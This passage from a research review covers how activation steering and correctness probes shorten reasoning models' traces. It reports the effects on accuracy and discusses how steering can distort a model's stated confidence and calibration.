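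In ordinary use, nobody knows in advance where the candidate answers will appear, so the researchers also steered weakly from the first token. Traces became 15.2% shorter for Olmo, 8.4% for Qwen3 and 20.0% for the distilled model, while accuracy fell by 2.3, 0.4 and 1.2 points respectively. Only Olmo's drop in accuracy was clearly larger than chance would explain.

Starting the steering after 5,000 tokens kept average accuracy within 0.7 points of normal but reduced the savings to between 3% and 10%. This fits the evidence that checks before the first answer correct more errors than later checks. However, many traces on the easier benchmarks end before 5,000 tokens, so part of the improvement in accuracy comes from steering fewer traces.

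### Separating reflection from other reasoning

A direction built by subtracting averages can also pick up other differences between the two sets. Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection Steering*, tried to remove some of these. They took the difference between reflective and non-reflective activations and subtracted the part that lay along the average of all the reasoning activations. They then used the gentler method, shrinking whatever already lay along the resulting direction, and only at layers where small trials had reduced reflection without making the model repeat itself endlessly.

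| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy, before → after | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MATH-500 | 95.1% → 94.9% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | GPQA-Diamond | 71.9% → 70.4% | 21.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 93.6% → 93.2% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | GPQA-Diamond | 57.6% → 56.1% | 9.6% |
| QwQ-32B | MATH-500 | 75.6% → 74.8% | 26.4% |
| QwQ-32B | GPQA-Diamond | 65.2% → 63.1% | 15.8% |

Steering reduced token use by an average of 16.9%. Accuracy fell in all six comparisons, by about 0.5 points on mathematics and 1.7 on science. Each drop is small enough to be noise, but if steering had no effect, accuracy would fall in all six only about once in 64 times. On another 500 mathematics problems held out for a final test, steering reduced Qwen3-30B-A3B's token use by 21.0% and its accuracy by 0.6 points.

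QwQ's scores on MATH-500 look too low. The same model solved 73% of the much harder AIME 2024 in the NoWait experiments, so Hu and colleagues' strict scoring may have marked some correct answers wrong because of their format.

Hu and colleagues' ablations show how much the choice of direction matters. In one run on GPQA-Diamond, the full method saved 20.9% of tokens with no loss of accuracy. Without the step that removes the direction's overlap with general reasoning, the saving rose to 43.4% but accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.2%. So if a cruder direction makes a model less accurate, the lost reflection isn't necessarily the cause. The researchers don't report how much reflection remained in the shortened traces, so the saved tokens may include other kinds of reasoning too.

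Zhang and colleagues also searched the dictionary from RISE, their sparse autoencoder method, for directions that made the model's next word more predictable. They called the result a confidence vector, where "confidence" means that the model puts most of its probability on a few words, not that it states a high chance of being right.

When they steered R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with this vector on AIME 2025, reflection steps fell from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9. Accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20.0%, a difference of one question out of 30. The researchers note that the drop is not statistically significant, but a test this small could easily miss a loss of several points.

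They applied the vector at the model's last layer, just before it outputs a word. Many steps that would have opened with "Wait" or "Alternatively" opened with numbers and calculations instead, so some of the effect may resemble that of banning those words. When they combined three such vectors and tuned the weights separately for each question, accuracy rose by up to 4.66 points, with 13.69% fewer tokens. This is a best case for one small model, but it suggests that accuracy can improve with less reflection if the steering suits the question.

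### Probes that predict whether an answer is right

Steering a model towards confidence makes it less likely to reconsider its answers, including wrong ones. A more selective method would stop the trace only when the answer is probably right. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the activations contain enough information to do this.

Researchers split traces from five distilled R1 models and QwQ-32B into chunks, each ending in a candidate answer. For each model and question set, they trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict from the activations at the end of a chunk whether its answer was right. When tested on the kind of question they were trained on, the probes nearly always had an AUROC above 0.7. Their expected calibration error (ECE) was mostly 0.10 or lower and never above 0.14.

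The probes were much less reliable on unfamiliar questions. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a probe trained on the MATH benchmark had an ECE of 0.03 on new MATH problems and 0.28 on the harder AIME problems. It would be risky to use a probe trained on easier problems to decide when to stop reasoning on harder ones.

On MATH, the researchers ended this model's traces as soon as the probe rated an answer at least 85% likely to be right. This cut token use by 24% and lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%. A 90% threshold cut token use by 19% with no loss of accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of candidate answers was up to five points less accurate than using the probe, for the same number of tokens. Much of the later reflection was therefore unnecessary, but the model didn't use its own information well enough to skip it.

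Other work uses correctness to define the steering direction. *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared activations from correct solutions, in which the final answer drew on the trace in an orderly way, with activations from incorrect, disorganised ones. Steering towards the first group raised accuracy by up to 2.6%.

### Is stated confidence still reliable after steering?

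None of the studies that turned down backtracking or reflection reports ECE, a Brier score or AUROC for the steered model's stated confidence. Hu and colleagues and the RISE researchers measured accuracy and length. Cheng and colleagues measured how steering changes stated confidence and accuracy, but in separate tests, and did not compare the two. The ECE in the probe study is for the probe's predictions, not for anything the model states.

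Cheng and colleagues' results still give a reason for concern. In their confidence test, the candidate answer was already written, so steering could not change whether it was correct. Steering towards confidence raised the average rating by 0.9 to 1.2 on a scale from 0 to 9, or by 0.10 to 0.13 in stated probability if 9 means certainty. That would make a well-calibrated model overconfident by the same amount, although it might improve the calibration of an underconfident one.

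Steering could also make it harder to tell good answers from bad ones by their confidence ratings. In Olmo, it raised the rating by about 2.5 for the least confident third of answers but only 0.4 for the most confident third. Bringing the ratings closer together does not affect AUROC if their order stays the same. But a model that states whole numbers would give more answers the same top rating, and these ties could lower AUROC.

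In one of the study's examples, Olmo was working on a competition problem whose answer is 107. Without steering, it gave 107 because it couldn't find a better arrangement, then raised the possibility that the answer was smaller. With steering, it continued from the same point, wrote that it had consistently arrived at 107, and finished. The answer was right, but the model had gained no new evidence for it. If the answer had been wrong, the same change in wording would have misled a reader.

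These ratings come from strong steering applied as the model stated its confidence. Someone who steers only the reasoning would steer less strongly and could stop before asking for a rating, but the steering might still affect that rating. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that steering just after an answer changed the confidence a model stated later, while steering at the answer's first token had no effect. The shortened trace might also raise confidence, as deleting rejected alternatives did in Yoon and colleagues' trace-editing experiment.

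Experiments on ordinary models confirm that a model's stated confidence can differ from its accuracy. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found that the direction for stated confidence was almost perpendicular to the one that predicted whether answers were right. When Llama-3.1-8B rated its confidence that it could solve MATH problems, without attempting them, steering raised its average rating from 45% to 86%. When the models solved problems and rated their confidence in the same response, stronger steering of confidence made them less accurate.

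A model that is more confident may also guess more. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 3 27B was allowed to decline questions, and did so 66.5% of the time when steered most strongly towards low confidence and 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence. If reasoning models respond the same way, steering to save tokens could turn some "I don't know" responses into wrong answers. Tests that count only right answers would not detect this.

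Steering can also improve calibration when designed to do so. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) weakened a direction for overconfidence in ordinary models, which improved both ECE and the Brier score. A moderate strength usually worked best. Miao and Ungar estimated from a model's activations how likely its answer was to be right, then steered its stated confidence to match, which improved calibration four- to sevenfold. Neither study tested reducing backtracking.

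Cheng and colleagues' two directions would be a good way to test that effect, because they reduce backtracking by similar amounts but change stated confidence by very different amounts. Researchers could steer the reasoning with each direction in turn, switching the steering off before asking for a confidence rating. If ECE rose equally with both, the lost backtracking would be the likely cause. If it rose mainly with the confidence direction, steering towards commitment might shorten traces with less damage to calibration.
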